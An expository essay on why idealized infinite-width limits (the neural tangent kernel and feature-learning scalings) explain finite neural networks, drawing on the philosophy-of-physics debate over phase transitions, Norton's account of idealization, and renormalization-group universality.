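# Idealized asymptotic limits as explanations in deep learning theory

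## What happens when a neural network is made infinitely wide

Deep learning theory tries to explain mathematically why training large neural networks on data works. Real networks are hard to analyse because billions of adjustable numbers change at once, and every change alters the effect of the others. Theorists therefore often study networks with infinitely many neurons in each layer, because their behaviour follows equations that a person can solve. Nobody has ever trained such a network, which raises a question for the philosophy of science as much as for computer science: why should a result about an infinite network explain a finite one?

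In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point to the ideal gas law as a precedent from physics. Its derivation assumes infinitely many particles, yet it accurately describes a finite amount of gas. Neural networks pose an extra difficulty because theorists can make them infinitely wide in more than one way, and the resulting networks behave differently.

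### Networks, training and width

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for the label "cat". Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the input values and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The next layer does the same with the results, and so on until the output. The weights in these sums are the network's parameters. The layers between input and output are hidden layers, and the number of neurons in a hidden layer is its width, written n. The hidden neurons' values for a given input are the network's internal representation of that input, also called its features.

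Training starts from random weights and a set of examples with known answers. A loss function, such as the squared difference between output and answer, measures how wrong the network is. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. The learning rate sets the step size. Theorists often let it shrink towards zero, which turns the discrete steps into a continuous path called gradient flow.

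Before training, the output of a wide network is a sum of many independent random contributions. By the central limit theorem, the outputs of randomly initialized networks therefore approach a Gaussian process as the width n grows, meaning that their values at any set of inputs jointly follow a bell-curve distribution. Radford Neal proved this for networks with one hidden layer in the 1990s, and others later extended it to deep, convolutional and attention networks (Halverson, 2026, *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*).

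### The neural tangent kernel

That result concerns untrained networks. Because all inputs share the same weights, adjusting the weights to fit one training example also changes the network's outputs for other inputs. To describe how the network learns, we need to know what those changes are.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures the spillover. Write f(x; θ) for the output on input x when the parameters have the values θ, and ∇f(x; θ) for the list of its derivatives with respect to every parameter. The NTK of two inputs is the inner product of their two lists:

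K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ)

It is large when the same changes of weights would move both outputs. Under gradient flow on half the squared error, with learning rate η and training examples x₁, x₂, … whose answers are y₁, y₂, …, the chain rule gives

df(x)/dt = −η Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) [f(xⱼ) − yⱼ]

The output at x changes in response to the error on every training example, with each error weighted by the kernel. This equation holds exactly at any width, but it is nearly useless as it stands. As Halverson notes, the kernel depends on all the parameters, changes as they change, and varies with the random starting weights.

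A first-order Taylor expansion around the initial parameters θ₀ shows when the difficulty goes away:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The right-hand side can be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in θ. Its gradient with respect to θ is ∇f(x; θ₀) for every θ, so its kernel never changes. Once K is constant, the equation for df/dt is a linear differential equation with constant coefficients, and the errors decay exponentially at rates that one can compute before training. Lee, Xiao and colleagues wrote out the solution in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019).

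Where training ends is familiar too. With a constant kernel and an initial output of zero, the fully trained network predicts

f(x) = Σⱼₖ K(x, xⱼ) (K⁻¹)ⱼₖ yₖ

where K⁻¹ is the inverse of the table of kernel values between training examples. This is kernel regression, a method older than deep learning. Kernel regression needs a function that scores how similar two inputs are, the kernel, and predicts the answer for a new input by weighing the known answers according to similarity. The inverse corrects for the similarity of the training examples to one another, so that the formula reproduces every known answer exactly. Ordinarily a statistician picks the kernel by hand; here the architecture of the network and the distribution of its initial weights determine it.

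The linear approximation is accurate only if the neglected terms of the expansion stay small. For a two-layer network with a smooth nonlinearity, an output divided by √n, and only the first layer trained, Sutherland (2024), in *Neural Tangent Kernels*, bounds the approximation's error by a constant times the squared distance the weights have moved, divided by √n. The approximation therefore improves with width, provided the weights do not have to move further as the network grows. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that, under the scaling they chose, the NTK stays constant during training in the infinite-width limit. Training in which the NTK stays almost constant is called the kernel regime, or lazy training. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024), which studies networks without nonlinearities, uses the same criterion and calls training "rich" when the NTK changes.

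For a finite network the kernel regime is an approximation, and theorems about it can require very large widths. *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy* (2019) cites proofs that gradient descent reaches zero training loss in this regime if the width is at least of the order of the fourth power of the number of training examples. Ignoring constants, that is about a trillion neurons per layer for a thousand examples. Such a condition is sufficient but may be far from necessary. A model small enough to solve on paper comes close to its kernel limit with a hundred neurons.

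### One model, two infinite limits

Take a network with one input, n hidden neurons and no nonlinearity. Neuron i multiplies the input by wᵢ, and the output layer multiplies the result by aᵢ. On the single input x = 1 the output is

s = c Σ aᵢwᵢ

where c is a fixed multiplier that may depend on the width. The model is linear in its input, but because it multiplies weights by weights it is nonlinear in its parameters, and that is the nonlinearity that matters for training. Simon and colleagues count linear networks among the most useful solvable cases because they keep many typical behaviours of deep learning.

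Every aᵢ starts at 1, half of the wᵢ start at 1, and the other half start at −1. The products cancel, so s starts at 0. We then train the model by gradient flow on the loss ½(s − y)² with target y = 1.

Suppose first that c = 1/√n. The derivative of s with respect to aᵢ is wᵢ/√n, and with respect to wᵢ it is aᵢ/√n. With only one input, the NTK is a single number:

K = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ² + wᵢ²)

At the start K = 2. Gradient flow moves each aᵢ at the rate η(y − s)wᵢ/√n and each wᵢ at the rate η(y − s)aᵢ/√n. Substituting these rates into the expressions for s and K yields

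ds/dt = η(y − s)K and dK/dt = (4/n) η(y − s)s

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and the learning rate, leaving K dK = (4/n) s ds. Hence K² − (4/n)s² stays at its initial value of 4 throughout training, and when the output reaches 1 the kernel equals √(4 + 4/n). At n = 100 this is 2.01, a rise of about 0.5%. For large n the relative rise is close to 1/(2n). This agrees with the general result in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams* (2019) that the kernel changes by order 1/n during training, which is a tighter estimate than the earlier 1/√n.

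Now let c = 1/n. Each derivative is smaller than before by a factor of √n, the NTK is smaller by a factor of n, and with the old learning rate the training would take n times as long. To compensate, multiply the learning rate by n. Let K stand for the same expression as before, which is now the NTK times that factor of n. The output again obeys ds/dt = η(y − s)K. The weights, however, now move at the rates η(y − s)wᵢ and η(y − s)aᵢ, with no √n underneath, and the kernel obeys

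dK/dt = 4η(y − s)s

This time K² − 4s² stays constant. The kernel ends at √8, or 2.83, which is 41% above its starting value. The formula no longer includes the width, so the kernel grows by 41% whether the network has ten neurons or ten billion.

| Width n | Sizes of the weights after training, c = 1/√n | Rise of the kernel, c = 1/√n | Sizes of the weights after training, c = 1/n | Rise of the kernel, c = 1/n |
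|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.17 and 0.86 | 4.9% | 1.55 and 0.64 | 41% |
| 100 | 1.05 and 0.95 | 0.5% | 1.55 and 0.64 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 1.005 and 0.995 | 0.005% | 1.55 and 0.64 | 41% |

The larger number in each pair is for the neurons whose two weights started with the same sign, which training strengthens. The smaller number is for the neurons that initially lowered the output.

The difference comes from how much each neuron must change to raise the output by 1. If the model divides the sum of products by √n, the products aᵢwᵢ need to rise by only 1/√n each on average, so each neuron barely moves when n is large. If the model divides by n, the products need to rise by 1 each on average, whatever the width. The distance travelled in parameter space, which determined how good the straight-line approximation was, therefore stays near 0.7 at every width in the first case and grows in proportion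 to √n in the second.

The outputs of the two infinite networks also approach the target at different rates. In the first network, K stays at 2 and the output follows 1 − e^(−2ηt), so the error decays exponentially, as in a linear system. In the second, the output follows ds/dt = 2η(1 − s)√(1 + s²), which remains nonlinear at infinite width because the kernel grows with the output.

Pehlevan and Bordelon (2023), in *Lecture Notes on Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Networks*, derive a law of the same form for infinitely wide two-layer linear networks with many inputs, assuming that the training inputs are uncorrelated and equal in size. Their law has an adjustable parameter γ₀. Setting γ₀ = 1 reproduces the second case above, and letting γ₀ go to zero gives the constant kernel. So the contrast between the two cases also holds with many inputs, though their exact solution requires the network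 to be linear.

### Why "the" infinite-width limit is several limits

The values of the hidden neurons in this model are the wᵢ. As the width grows, their change during training vanishes in the first case but not in the second. Feature learning means a change in the internal representations that does not vanish at large width. Simon and colleagues observe that researchers still disagree about a full definition, but all require at least that the hidden activations on a given input move away from their initial values. By that minimal standard, the second infinite network learns features and the first does not.

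This difference came from the network's parametrization, not its size. The parametrization is the rule for how initial weights, output multipliers and learning rates change with width. Without such a rule, the limit as n goes to infinity is not fully defined.

For deeper networks, Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, arranges the possible rules along one scale. He requires that the output change at a rate independent of width and that every layer contribute to the learning. He finds that these requirements leave one free choice, which is how fast the total change in the hidden representation grows with the width n. This change scales as n^r, with r between 0 and ½ inclusive. The second-order term of the Taylor expansion is then of order n^(2r−1), so it vanishes at infinite width unless r = ½. As r increases, a finite network passes smoothly from kernel training to feature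 learning. The transition is abrupt only at infinite width, where feature learning occurs at r = ½ and every smaller r gives the kernel regime. The sharp division between the two regimes that dominates the theoretical literature is therefore partly a product of the limit.

Scaling also matters in networks of modest width. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate one with three. With a small multiplier on the output, the neurons' weights grew and clustered around the three directions to be learned. With a multiplier 300 times as large, the loss still fell but the weights hardly moved. Great width is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for lazy training.

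Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, show that the rule used to widen a network can determine whether widening helps or hurts its performance. They widened an image classifier from width 64 under two rules, with the same starting network in both cases. Under the parametrization that leads to the kernel regime, wider versions had a higher test loss. Wider versions did better under the maximal update parametrization (muP), which makes every layer learn features at infinite width.

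An infinite limit is a property of a sequence of networks rather than of a single finite network, and in this experiment the same network of width 64 belongs to both sequences. To infer that a very wide network behaves like a kernel method, one must therefore first show that the kernel sequence is the relevant one, and then that the network is far enough along it.

Even when people have the right sequence of networks, they disagree about what its infinite member explains. In the philosophy of physics, the dispute centres on phase transitions such as boiling. Some hold that the infinite system is indispensable to explaining them, others that it is a convenient stand-in for a large finite one. A different tradition values limits because they show which microscopic details don't affect large-scale behaviour. Physicists who use large-N expansions take the infinite system as a first term and calculate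 corrections in powers of 1/N. Among machine learning researchers, critics of the kernel limit say it describes the wrong regime, while its defenders regard it as a step towards the feature-learning limits. Simon and colleagues say many theorists believe, without having made the idea precise, that practical networks are noisy finite approximations to infinite ones. They call this belief the Discretization Hypothesis. A related dispute concerns arguments about AI risk that assume an agent with perfect optimization or unlimited computation, which idealize competence instead of width.

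## Whether phase transitions need infinitely many particles

The philosophers' dispute about infinite limits centres on phase transitions, which are abrupt changes in the large-scale properties of a substance, such as boiling, freezing or the loss of magnetism in hot iron. The standard explanation assumes infinitely many particles, but a litre of water boils even though it contains a finite number of molecules, about 3 × 10²⁵.

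### Why a finite system has no sharp transition

Thermodynamics relates large-scale quantities such as temperature, pressure and density. In statistical mechanics, physicists try to derive those relations from the behaviour of the particles. Both theories use the free energy, whose derivatives give the measurable properties of a substance. For example, the volume of a given amount of water is a first derivative of its free energy. Since the volume jumps when water boils, the free energy has a kink at the boiling point. More generally, physicists define a phase transition as a point where the free energy is not analytic, meaning that no Taylor series reproduces the function around that point.

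Menon and Callender, in *Turn and Face The Strange … Ch-Ch-Changes*, explain why statistical mechanics cannot produce such a point for a finite system. Each possible state s of the system has an energy Eₛ. The partition function adds up one exponential for every state:

Z = Σₛ exp(−Eₛ/kT)

Here T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperatures into energies. The free energy is F = −kT ln Z. Each exponential is analytic, and so is any finite sum of them. Every term is positive, so Z is positive, and the logarithm is analytic at every positive number. The free energy is therefore analytic too. Adding particles lengthens the sum, but the argument holds as long as the sum is finite.

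Physicists were slow to agree on what to do about this. Butterfield and Bouatta (2011) recall in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* that Kramers put the need for infinite systems to a vote at a meeting in 1937. In 1944 Lars Onsager derived a phase transition in a simple two-dimensional model of a magnet from its partition function alone. He worked in the thermodynamic limit, in which the number of particles and the volume both go to infinity while the density stays the same. The sum then has infinitely many terms, so the argument above no longer applies.

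Together, these results seem to imply that real systems, such as water in a kettle, cannot undergo phase transitions. In 2001 the philosopher Craig Callender expressed the conflict as four propositions that cannot all be true: real systems have finitely many particles; real systems undergo phase transitions; a phase transition requires a singularity, a point where the free energy is not analytic; and statistical mechanics describes phase transitions correctly. Most of the argument since then has been about the singularity.

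### A magnet with N spins

The Ising model, which Onsager solved in two dimensions, makes it easy to calculate how far a finite magnet is from having a singularity. It represents a magnet as a grid of N sites, each with a spin that points up or down. Neighbouring spins have lower energy when they align. Below a critical temperature, this tendency to align outweighs the disordering effect of heat, and most spins point the same way.

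Write h for the external magnetic field and m₀ for the average magnetic moment per spin when the magnet has settled in one direction. Well below the critical temperature, nearly all the probability falls on two groups of states, one with total moment +Nm₀ and the other with −Nm₀. If we ignore the rare states in between, the whole magnet acts as a single giant spin. Its energy is −Nm₀h when it points along the field and +Nm₀h when it points against it. Apart from a constant factor, the partition function is

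Z = exp(Nm₀h/kT) + exp(−Nm₀h/kT)

and the average magnetization per spin at equilibrium is

m = m₀ tanh(Nm₀h/kT)

The hyperbolic tangent rises smoothly from −1 to 1, mostly while its argument goes from −1 to 1. The magnetization therefore reverses over a range of fields that extends about kT/(Nm₀) to either side of zero. If m₀ is the magnetic moment of one electron and the magnet is at room temperature, kT/(Nm₀) is 0.45 tesla for a thousand spins. That is roughly nine thousand times the Earth's magnetic field, and any laboratory could trace the curve. For 10²³ spins it is 4.5 × 10⁻²¹ tesla, which is too small for any magnetometer to detect, so the reversal would look like a jump even though the formula is smooth.

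In this approximation the free energy per spin is −(kT/N) ln[2 cosh(Nm₀h/kT)]. As N grows it approaches −m₀|h|, which has a kink at h = 0, and the two never differ by more than (kT/N) ln 2. So the free energy per spin of a large magnet is close to that of an infinite one at every value of the field. However, the slope of the magnetization at zero field is Nm₀²/kT, which grows without bound as N increases, while in the infinite magnet the slope there is undefined. The magnetization at zero field also depends on the order of the limits. If N goes to infinity first and a positive field then shrinks to zero, the magnetization stays at m₀. If the field shrinks to zero first, the magnetization is zero for every N, so it remains zero as N goes to infinity.

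The finite magnet's free energy does have singularities, but at imaginary values of the field, which are not physically possible. Yang and Lee showed in 1952 how to find them by allowing the field to be complex. Here Z is zero, and the free energy is singular, when h = ±iπkT/(2Nm₀). As N increases, these zeros move towards the real axis, but they reach it only in the infinite limit. Both sides of the debate accept this mathematics but disagree about whether the finite magnet's steep curve or the infinite magnet's jump explains what happens in a piece of iron.

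### The case that the infinite limit is indispensable

Batterman (2004), in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*, defends a proposal he calls "manifestly outlandish", that understanding real, finite systems requires idealizing them as infinite. He distinguishes physical discontinuities from the mathematical ones that represent them. Liquid water and steam differ in kind, as do magnetized and unmagnetized iron. In his view, the change from one to the other is a physical discontinuity, and describing it faithfully requires a function with a kink. The partition function of a finite system never has one. Without the thermodynamic limit, he argues, statistical mechanics could not establish that a substance has distinct phases.

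Batterman rejects the natural reply that a very steep curve is close enough to a jump. He distinguishes two types of limit. In a regular limit, the behaviour of the finite systems smoothly approaches that of the infinite one, as special relativity approaches Newtonian mechanics when velocities become small. In a singular limit, the infinite system behaves fundamentally differently from every finite system on the way to it. He thinks closeness is then the wrong standard, because a smooth curve remains smooth however steep it is.

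Batterman accepts idealizations that he calls controllable, such as a frictionless plane, where a physicist can put a little friction back and calculate what changes. He accepts that the infinite limit is controllable for most states of matter, and that a finite system may in some sense approximate the jump in a transition like that of the magnet above. His strongest claim is about critical points, where the difference between two phases disappears. Near a critical point, the magnetization is proportional to a power of the distance from the critical temperature. The measured power is about 0.325, but mean field theory, which replaces the neighbours of each spin with their average, predicts 0.5. The theory fails because it ignores fluctuations, which extend across the whole material near the critical point.

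This failure is weaker evidence for Batterman's conclusion than it may seem. As he points out, mean field theory takes the number of particles to infinity and still gets the wrong power, so the infinite limit is not enough for a correct account of critical points. The limit could still be necessary, but Menon and Callender note that physicists routinely study critical behaviour with computer simulations, all of which are finite.

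Batterman has a second example that does not depend on phase transitions. When a drop falls from a tap, the neck of water above it narrows to nothing in a finite time, and the equations of fluid dynamics develop a singularity. Those equations treat water as continuous although it is made of molecules, yet they correctly give the shape of the neck as it breaks, which hardly depends on the molecular details. Batterman (2008), in *Idealization and modeling*, compares this analysis with molecular simulations of tiny droplets and concludes that the continuum is "explanatorily ineliminable". This argument relies more on the irrelevance of the details than on discontinuities, and it could succeed even if his account of phase transitions fails.

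### Limit properties and limit systems

Callender responded to the puzzle by giving up the proposition about singularities. In passages that Batterman quotes, Callender accuses physicists of "taking thermodynamics too seriously". Thermodynamics represents boiling as a singularity for good practical reasons, but that doesn't mean statistical mechanics must do the same. Analytic functions that approximate a singularity describe the boiling in real kettles.

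Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, makes this position more precise by asking what a limit is supposed to describe. He defines an approximation as an inexact description of the system of interest, and an idealization as a second system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties describe the first one inexactly. For a stone falling through thin air, "its speed is about gt" is an approximation, while a stone falling through a vacuum, whose speed is exactly gt, is an idealization. We can always turn an idealization into an approximation by keeping the formula and discarding the second system. The reverse step can fail, and Norton uses simple geometry to show how.

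He considers solids that grow without end and follows the ratio of surface area to volume.

| Growing solid | Limit of the ratio | Infinite solid | Ratio of the infinite solid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule: a cylinder of radius 1 with round caps, growing longer | 2 | Infinite cylinder | 2 |
| Sphere with growing radius | 0 | None | None |
| Ellipsoid: a sphere of radius 1 stretched along one axis | 3π/4, or about 2.36 | Infinite cylinder | 2 |

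The infinite cylinder has the ratio that the capsules approach, so it can stand in for a long capsule. The sphere's ratio, 3/r, approaches zero, but no infinite sphere exists to have that ratio, because a sphere consists of points at equal distance from a centre and no point is infinitely far from another. Zero is still a good approximation for very large spheres. The ellipsoids do have an infinite counterpart, the cylinder, but its ratio is 2, while very long ellipsoids have a ratio close to 2.36 because they taper along their entire length. Someone who studied the infinite cylinder to learn about long ellipsoids would get the wrong ratio.

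The same mismatch occurs in physics. Norton describes a row of masses joined by springs, a simple model of a crystal. A finite row at rest stays at rest, but an infinite row can start moving spontaneously, with the disturbance coming in from infinitely far away. This violates both determinism and the conservation of energy, so mathematicians who work with infinite systems add conditions to rule out such motions. Norton takes this as evidence that the finite systems have authority over the infinite one, since physicists correct the infinite system when they conflict.

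Norton (2012), in *Infinite Idealizations*, adds an example in which the limit properties contradict one another. Engineers speak of reversible heat transfer, in which heat flows between two bodies at the same temperature without creating entropy. If 100 units of heat flow from a body at temperature 10 to one at temperature 9 in one unit of time, the transfer creates 1.11 units of entropy. If the temperature difference is a thousand times smaller, the transfer takes a thousand times as long and creates only 0.001 units. In the limit, the heat is still 100, while the temperature difference and the entropy are zero. No process has all three properties, because heat does not flow between bodies at equal temperatures, but the three values still describe very slow transfers extremely well.

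Norton believes that phase transitions require only approximation. A physicist can calculate the free energy per particle as a function of N, let N go to infinity, and use the resulting kinked curve to describe a large finite sample. This does not require a system with infinitely many particles. Such a system, if it exists, adds no information to the curve when it behaves well and is misleading when it behaves badly. Norton also points out that a true discontinuity in an ordinary substance would refute the atomic theory of matter, since finitely many atoms cannot produce one. He quotes the physicist Michael Fisher, who reported that experiments on deliberately small samples show rounded transitions.

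This answers the claim that we need an infinite system, but it leaves part of Batterman's view intact, because the kinked curve is still a singular function and Norton uses it too. The remaining dispute is whether the kink contributes to the explanation or only makes the calculation easier. For the magnet, it only makes the calculation easier. The smooth hyperbolic tangent formula covers everything one can measure on the finite magnet, including the width of the reversal and its dependence on temperature and N, which the kinked curve leaves out. The answer is less clear at critical points, where no equally simple finite formula is available.

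### Novel behaviour before the limit

Anyone who holds that finite systems can undergo phase transitions still has to explain why boiling seems so different from ordinary warming. In *Less is Different*, Butterfield (2011) argues that phase transitions can be both emergent and reducible to the behaviour of particles, a combination many philosophers regard as impossible. He calls behaviour emergent if it is robust and novel compared with that of the system's components, and he takes reduction to be essentially deduction. He argues that one can deduce novel behaviour by taking a limit first, as Onsager did.

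His second claim is that a weaker version of the novel behaviour already appears before the limit, and that only this weaker version is physically real. In the magnet, the strong version is the jump and the weak version is the steep rise. The magnetization of a single spin in a field also follows a hyperbolic tangent, so its curve has the same form as the curve for 10²³ spins. But the larger magnet's curve is about 10²³ times steeper at zero field. Anyone who measured the two cases would describe them differently, although no sharp line divides them.

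Paul Mainwood's doctoral thesis, *Is more different* (2006), suggests a definition that fits this view, which Butterfield and Bouatta endorse. A finite system undergoes a phase transition if the limit of its free energy has a singularity. To exclude tiny systems, one can also require that N be large enough. With that requirement, the definition still includes the boiling of water in a kettle but excludes any transition in a square of four spins. "Large enough" is vague, but Butterfield and Bouatta reply that "boil" is vague too.

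They also describe a case in which a more realistic treatment removes an apparent singularity. Near a critical point, spins influence each other over a distance called the correlation length, which grows as the temperature approaches the critical value. While this length is much smaller than the sample, measurements match those expected for an infinite system. Once it becomes comparable to the length of the sample, the apparent singularities become tall, narrow peaks of finite height. In an ordinary sample, this happens so close to the critical temperature that experimental error usually hides it. Whether the infinite description is valid therefore depends on the ratio of these two lengths, and a large N alone does not guarantee it.

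### What exactly would fail to reduce

Menon and Callender separate three claims that people may have in mind when they call phase transitions irreducible. The weakest is that the concept is new. In finite statistical mechanics, ice melting at 273 K differs only in degree from ice warming slightly at 260 K. They accept some novelty here but consider it harmless, since the theory of molecules also has no concept of a can opener. A stronger claim is that statistical mechanics cannot explain why the infinite description works so well. The strongest, which they attribute to Batterman, is that real samples contain discontinuities that the theory of finitely many particles cannot describe.

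They answer the middle claim by comparing phase transitions with a less controversial idealization. In thermodynamics, physicists assume that two identical blocks of iron have exactly twice the energy of one. Strictly, this is false for every finite block, because particles near the surface have fewer neighbours. Surface effects grow with the square of a block's length and the volume grows with the cube, so the relative error shrinks as the block gets larger. In a cube of 1,000 particles, 488 lie on the surface, compared with only about one in eight million in a cube of 10²³. This calculation explains why the idealization works, and it uses only finite blocks.

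Some phase transitions are a problem for the view that the infinite limit is part of what a phase transition is. Clusters of sodium atoms change from a solid-like to a liquid-like state, and astronomers apply statistical mechanics to galaxies that attract one another by gravity, but neither kind of system has a well-defined thermodynamic limit. Physicists have therefore proposed definitions that work for finite N. According to one, a transition like boiling occurs when the curve of temperature against energy bends backwards, as it can in finite systems, so that adding energy lowers the temperature over some range. Menon and Callender concede that none of these definitions covers exactly the changes classed as phase transitions in thermodynamics, but they add that the standard definition does not either.

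Other philosophers draw on both positions. In *Interpreting Quantum Theories* (2011), Laura Ruetsche notes that a finite quantum system has only one equilibrium state at a given temperature, so it cannot represent two phases coexisting, whereas an infinite system can have several. She argues that this additional structure helps explain phase transitions and deserves to be taken seriously, without claiming that any sample is infinite. Shech (2012), in *What is the “Paradox of Phase Transitions?”*, regards the puzzle as a pseudo-paradox. He distinguishes a representation that merely denotes a thing from one that serves as a guide to what exists. An infinite model of a magnet can denote a piece of iron without implying that the iron contains a singularity. Palacios, in a doctoral thesis, concludes that infinite idealizations are useful but that phase transitions are compatible with reduction,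 even at critical points, which involve two infinite limits.

Under these positions, users of a limit still have to say how features of the infinite model translate into claims about the finite system. *Unlocking limits* calls such a translation rule a limit key, under which the features of the model are limits of the features of the target. The translation is easy for a kettle because N is so large, but neural networks are much smaller.

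### A network is a small system

A hidden layer in a practical network commonly has between 10³ and 10⁴ neurons. A magnet with that many spins would need a field of between 0.045 and 0.45 tesla to reverse, so its magnetization curve would be visibly gradual. Random variation is also much larger at this size. The kernel of an untrained network is an average over neurons, and its relative variation between random initializations is about 1/√n. That is about 3% for a thousand neurons and 1% for ten thousand, compared with three parts in a trillion for 10²³. Physicists usually ignore finite-size effects because their systems have so many particles. Practical networks have too few neurons to justify this in advance, though later work has measured how much these effects matter in trained networks.

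Small size also affects the boundary between the kernel regime and feature learning. Karkada's exponent r runs from 0 (the standard kernel scaling) to ½ (feature learning). For r between these values, consider the model with one input and two layers of weights, with output multiplier c = n^(−½−r). The same calculation as before shows that its kernel grows by a factor of √(1 + n^(2r−1)) by the end of training.

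| Width n | Rise of the kernel, r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.05% | 1.6% | 12% | 41% |
| 10⁴ | 0.005% | 0.5% | 7.6% | 41% |
| 10²³ | below 10⁻²⁰% | below 10⁻⁹% | 0.001% | 41% |
| Infinite | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41% |

The abrupt boundary at infinite width corresponds to the magnet's jump, and the smooth change at finite widths corresponds to its steep curve. At a width of 10²³, the boundary would be sharp for practical purposes except very close to r = ½. At a width of a thousand, it is visibly rounded, and a network with r = 0.4 does not clearly belong to either regime. Adapting Batterman's argument to claim that the infinite limit is indispensable to explaining the two regimes would require a real discontinuity between them in finite networks, which this model does not have at practical widths.

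Norton does not discuss neural networks, but his test can be applied to their limits. In the kernel scaling, the change in each weight shrinks to zero as the width grows, while the output still moves from 0 to 1. A network cannot change its output if none of its weights change, so no single infinite network can have both limit properties, just as no single process can transfer heat at zero temperature difference. The predictions do belong to a well-defined system, kernel regression, but it is a different system, with fixed features and no neurons. The feature-learning scaling of the same model is more like the capsule. Its output is an average over neurons, which is meaningful for an infinite population. Half the neurons end with a product of weights of 2.41 and the other half with −0.41, so the mean is 1.

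The kernel limit can thus be read in two ways, which require different evidence. Someone who uses it to explain a real network needs to read it as a claim about limit properties: that some specific quantity, such as the training loss or the predictions on new inputs, is close to its limiting value at the network's actual width and scaling. The infinite network does not have to resemble the real one in any other respect. Norton remarks that a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block when we ask how blocks stack, but not when we ask whether they float. Similarly, kernel regression might correctly describe how fast a network's error falls but be useless for explaining what its neurons come to represent.

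Critics are right that the kernel limit is a different machine from a finite network, but this alone does not refute a claim about limit properties. They must also show that the quantity in question does not approach its kernel value in the relevant sequence of networks, or that it is still far from that value at a width of a few thousand. The change in hidden features under the feature-learning scaling meets the first condition in the toy model, because widening the model never brings its kernel closer to being constant.

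## The view that limits explain because details do not matter

The neck of a breaking water drop has nearly the same shape whatever the molecules are like, which is why Batterman thinks a model that treats the water as a continuous fluid can explain it. More generally, he argues that an unrealistic model explains a real system when both belong to a class whose large-scale behaviour does not depend on the details in which they differ. Physicists call this independence universality and call such a class a universality class. If infinitely wide networks and practical ones belonged to the same class, their difference in width would not affect their large-scale behaviour.

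### The central limit theorem as a renormalization step

Physicists use the renormalization group to find out which details matter. They average out the smallest-scale detail of a system, rescale the result so they can compare it with the original, and repeat. Jona-Lasinio's *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory* shows that the central limit theorem is a simple case of this procedure.

Suppose we draw many independent random numbers from one distribution with mean zero, group them in pairs, and replace each pair x₁, x₂ by (x₁ + x₂)/√2. The new numbers are also independent and have the same variance, but their distribution can have a different shape. We can describe the change using cumulants. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. When the variance is 1, the third is the skewness, which measures lopsidedness, and the fourth is the excess kurtosis, which measures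 how heavy the tails are compared with those of a Gaussian.

Cumulants of independent numbers add, so summing a pair doubles each of them. Dividing by √2 then divides the r-th cumulant by 2^(r/2). One step therefore has the effect

κᵣ → 2^(1−r/2) κᵣ

which is the form that Ashworth, Liò and Caso (2025), in *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations*, use. Each step divides the skewness by √2 and the excess kurtosis by 2. The table follows two very different distributions: waiting times between random events, which are exponentially distributed, and coin flips scored as +1 or −1.

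| Steps | Original numbers in each sum | Skewness, waiting times | Excess kurtosis, waiting times | Excess kurtosis, coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | −2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.06 | 0.006 | −0.002 |

All cumulants of a Gaussian beyond the second are zero, so the step leaves a Gaussian unchanged. The Gaussian is therefore a fixed point, and both distributions flow towards it. Physicists call a perturbation relevant if each step enlarges it, irrelevant if each step shrinks it, and marginal if its size stays the same. Here the mean is relevant, because each step multiplies it by √2. A mean of 0.1 would grow to 3.2 in ten steps, which is why the theorem requires subtracting the mean first. The variance is marginal and sets the spread of the final bell curve. Every higher cumulant is irrelevant. The theorem also covers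 distributions that have finite variance but lack higher cumulants.

The same calculation shows that universality fails when the variance is infinite, because dividing by √2 is then the wrong rescaling. In *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group*, Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues (2010) changed the rescaling and obtained other fixed points, the Lévy stable laws. One of them is the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the average of two independent draws is exactly as spread out as a single draw.

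Universality can also fail if the numbers depend on one another. Jona-Lasinio studies a model that joins spins into pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, with an interaction at each level that favours equal signs. A constant c between 1 and 2 controls how the interaction changes from level to level. For c = 1.5 and Gaussian spins with variance 1, his formula gives the rescaled sum a variance of 2.5 at an inverse temperature of 0.1, and a variance of 10 at 0.15. At 1/6, the critical point, the variance becomes infinite. Dividing the sum by a different factor then gives a finite limit with its own fixed point, which is not Gaussian if c is below √2.

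### Why magnets and fluids share an exponent

Physicists had evidence of universality from real materials before they could explain it. Below its critical temperature, a fluid can exist as liquid and vapour side by side. As the temperature rises towards the critical value, the difference between their densities shrinks to zero in proportion to the remaining temperature difference raised to a power β. Fluids can have very different critical temperatures, such as 647 K for water and 304 K for carbon dioxide. Yet when Guggenheim plotted the densities and temperatures of eight fluids in 1945, dividing each by its critical value, the data fell on a single curve.

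Magnets follow the same law, with magnetization in place of the density difference. In Leo Kadanoff's words, within a class "only the names of the variables are changed". *Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman, 2017) reproduces values of β that Kadanoff collected in 1971, including 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon and 0.315 for the three-dimensional Ising magnet. Later work has brought both close to 0.326. The two-dimensional Ising magnet has β = 1/8, so β depends on the number of dimensions but not on whether the system is a gas or a magnet.

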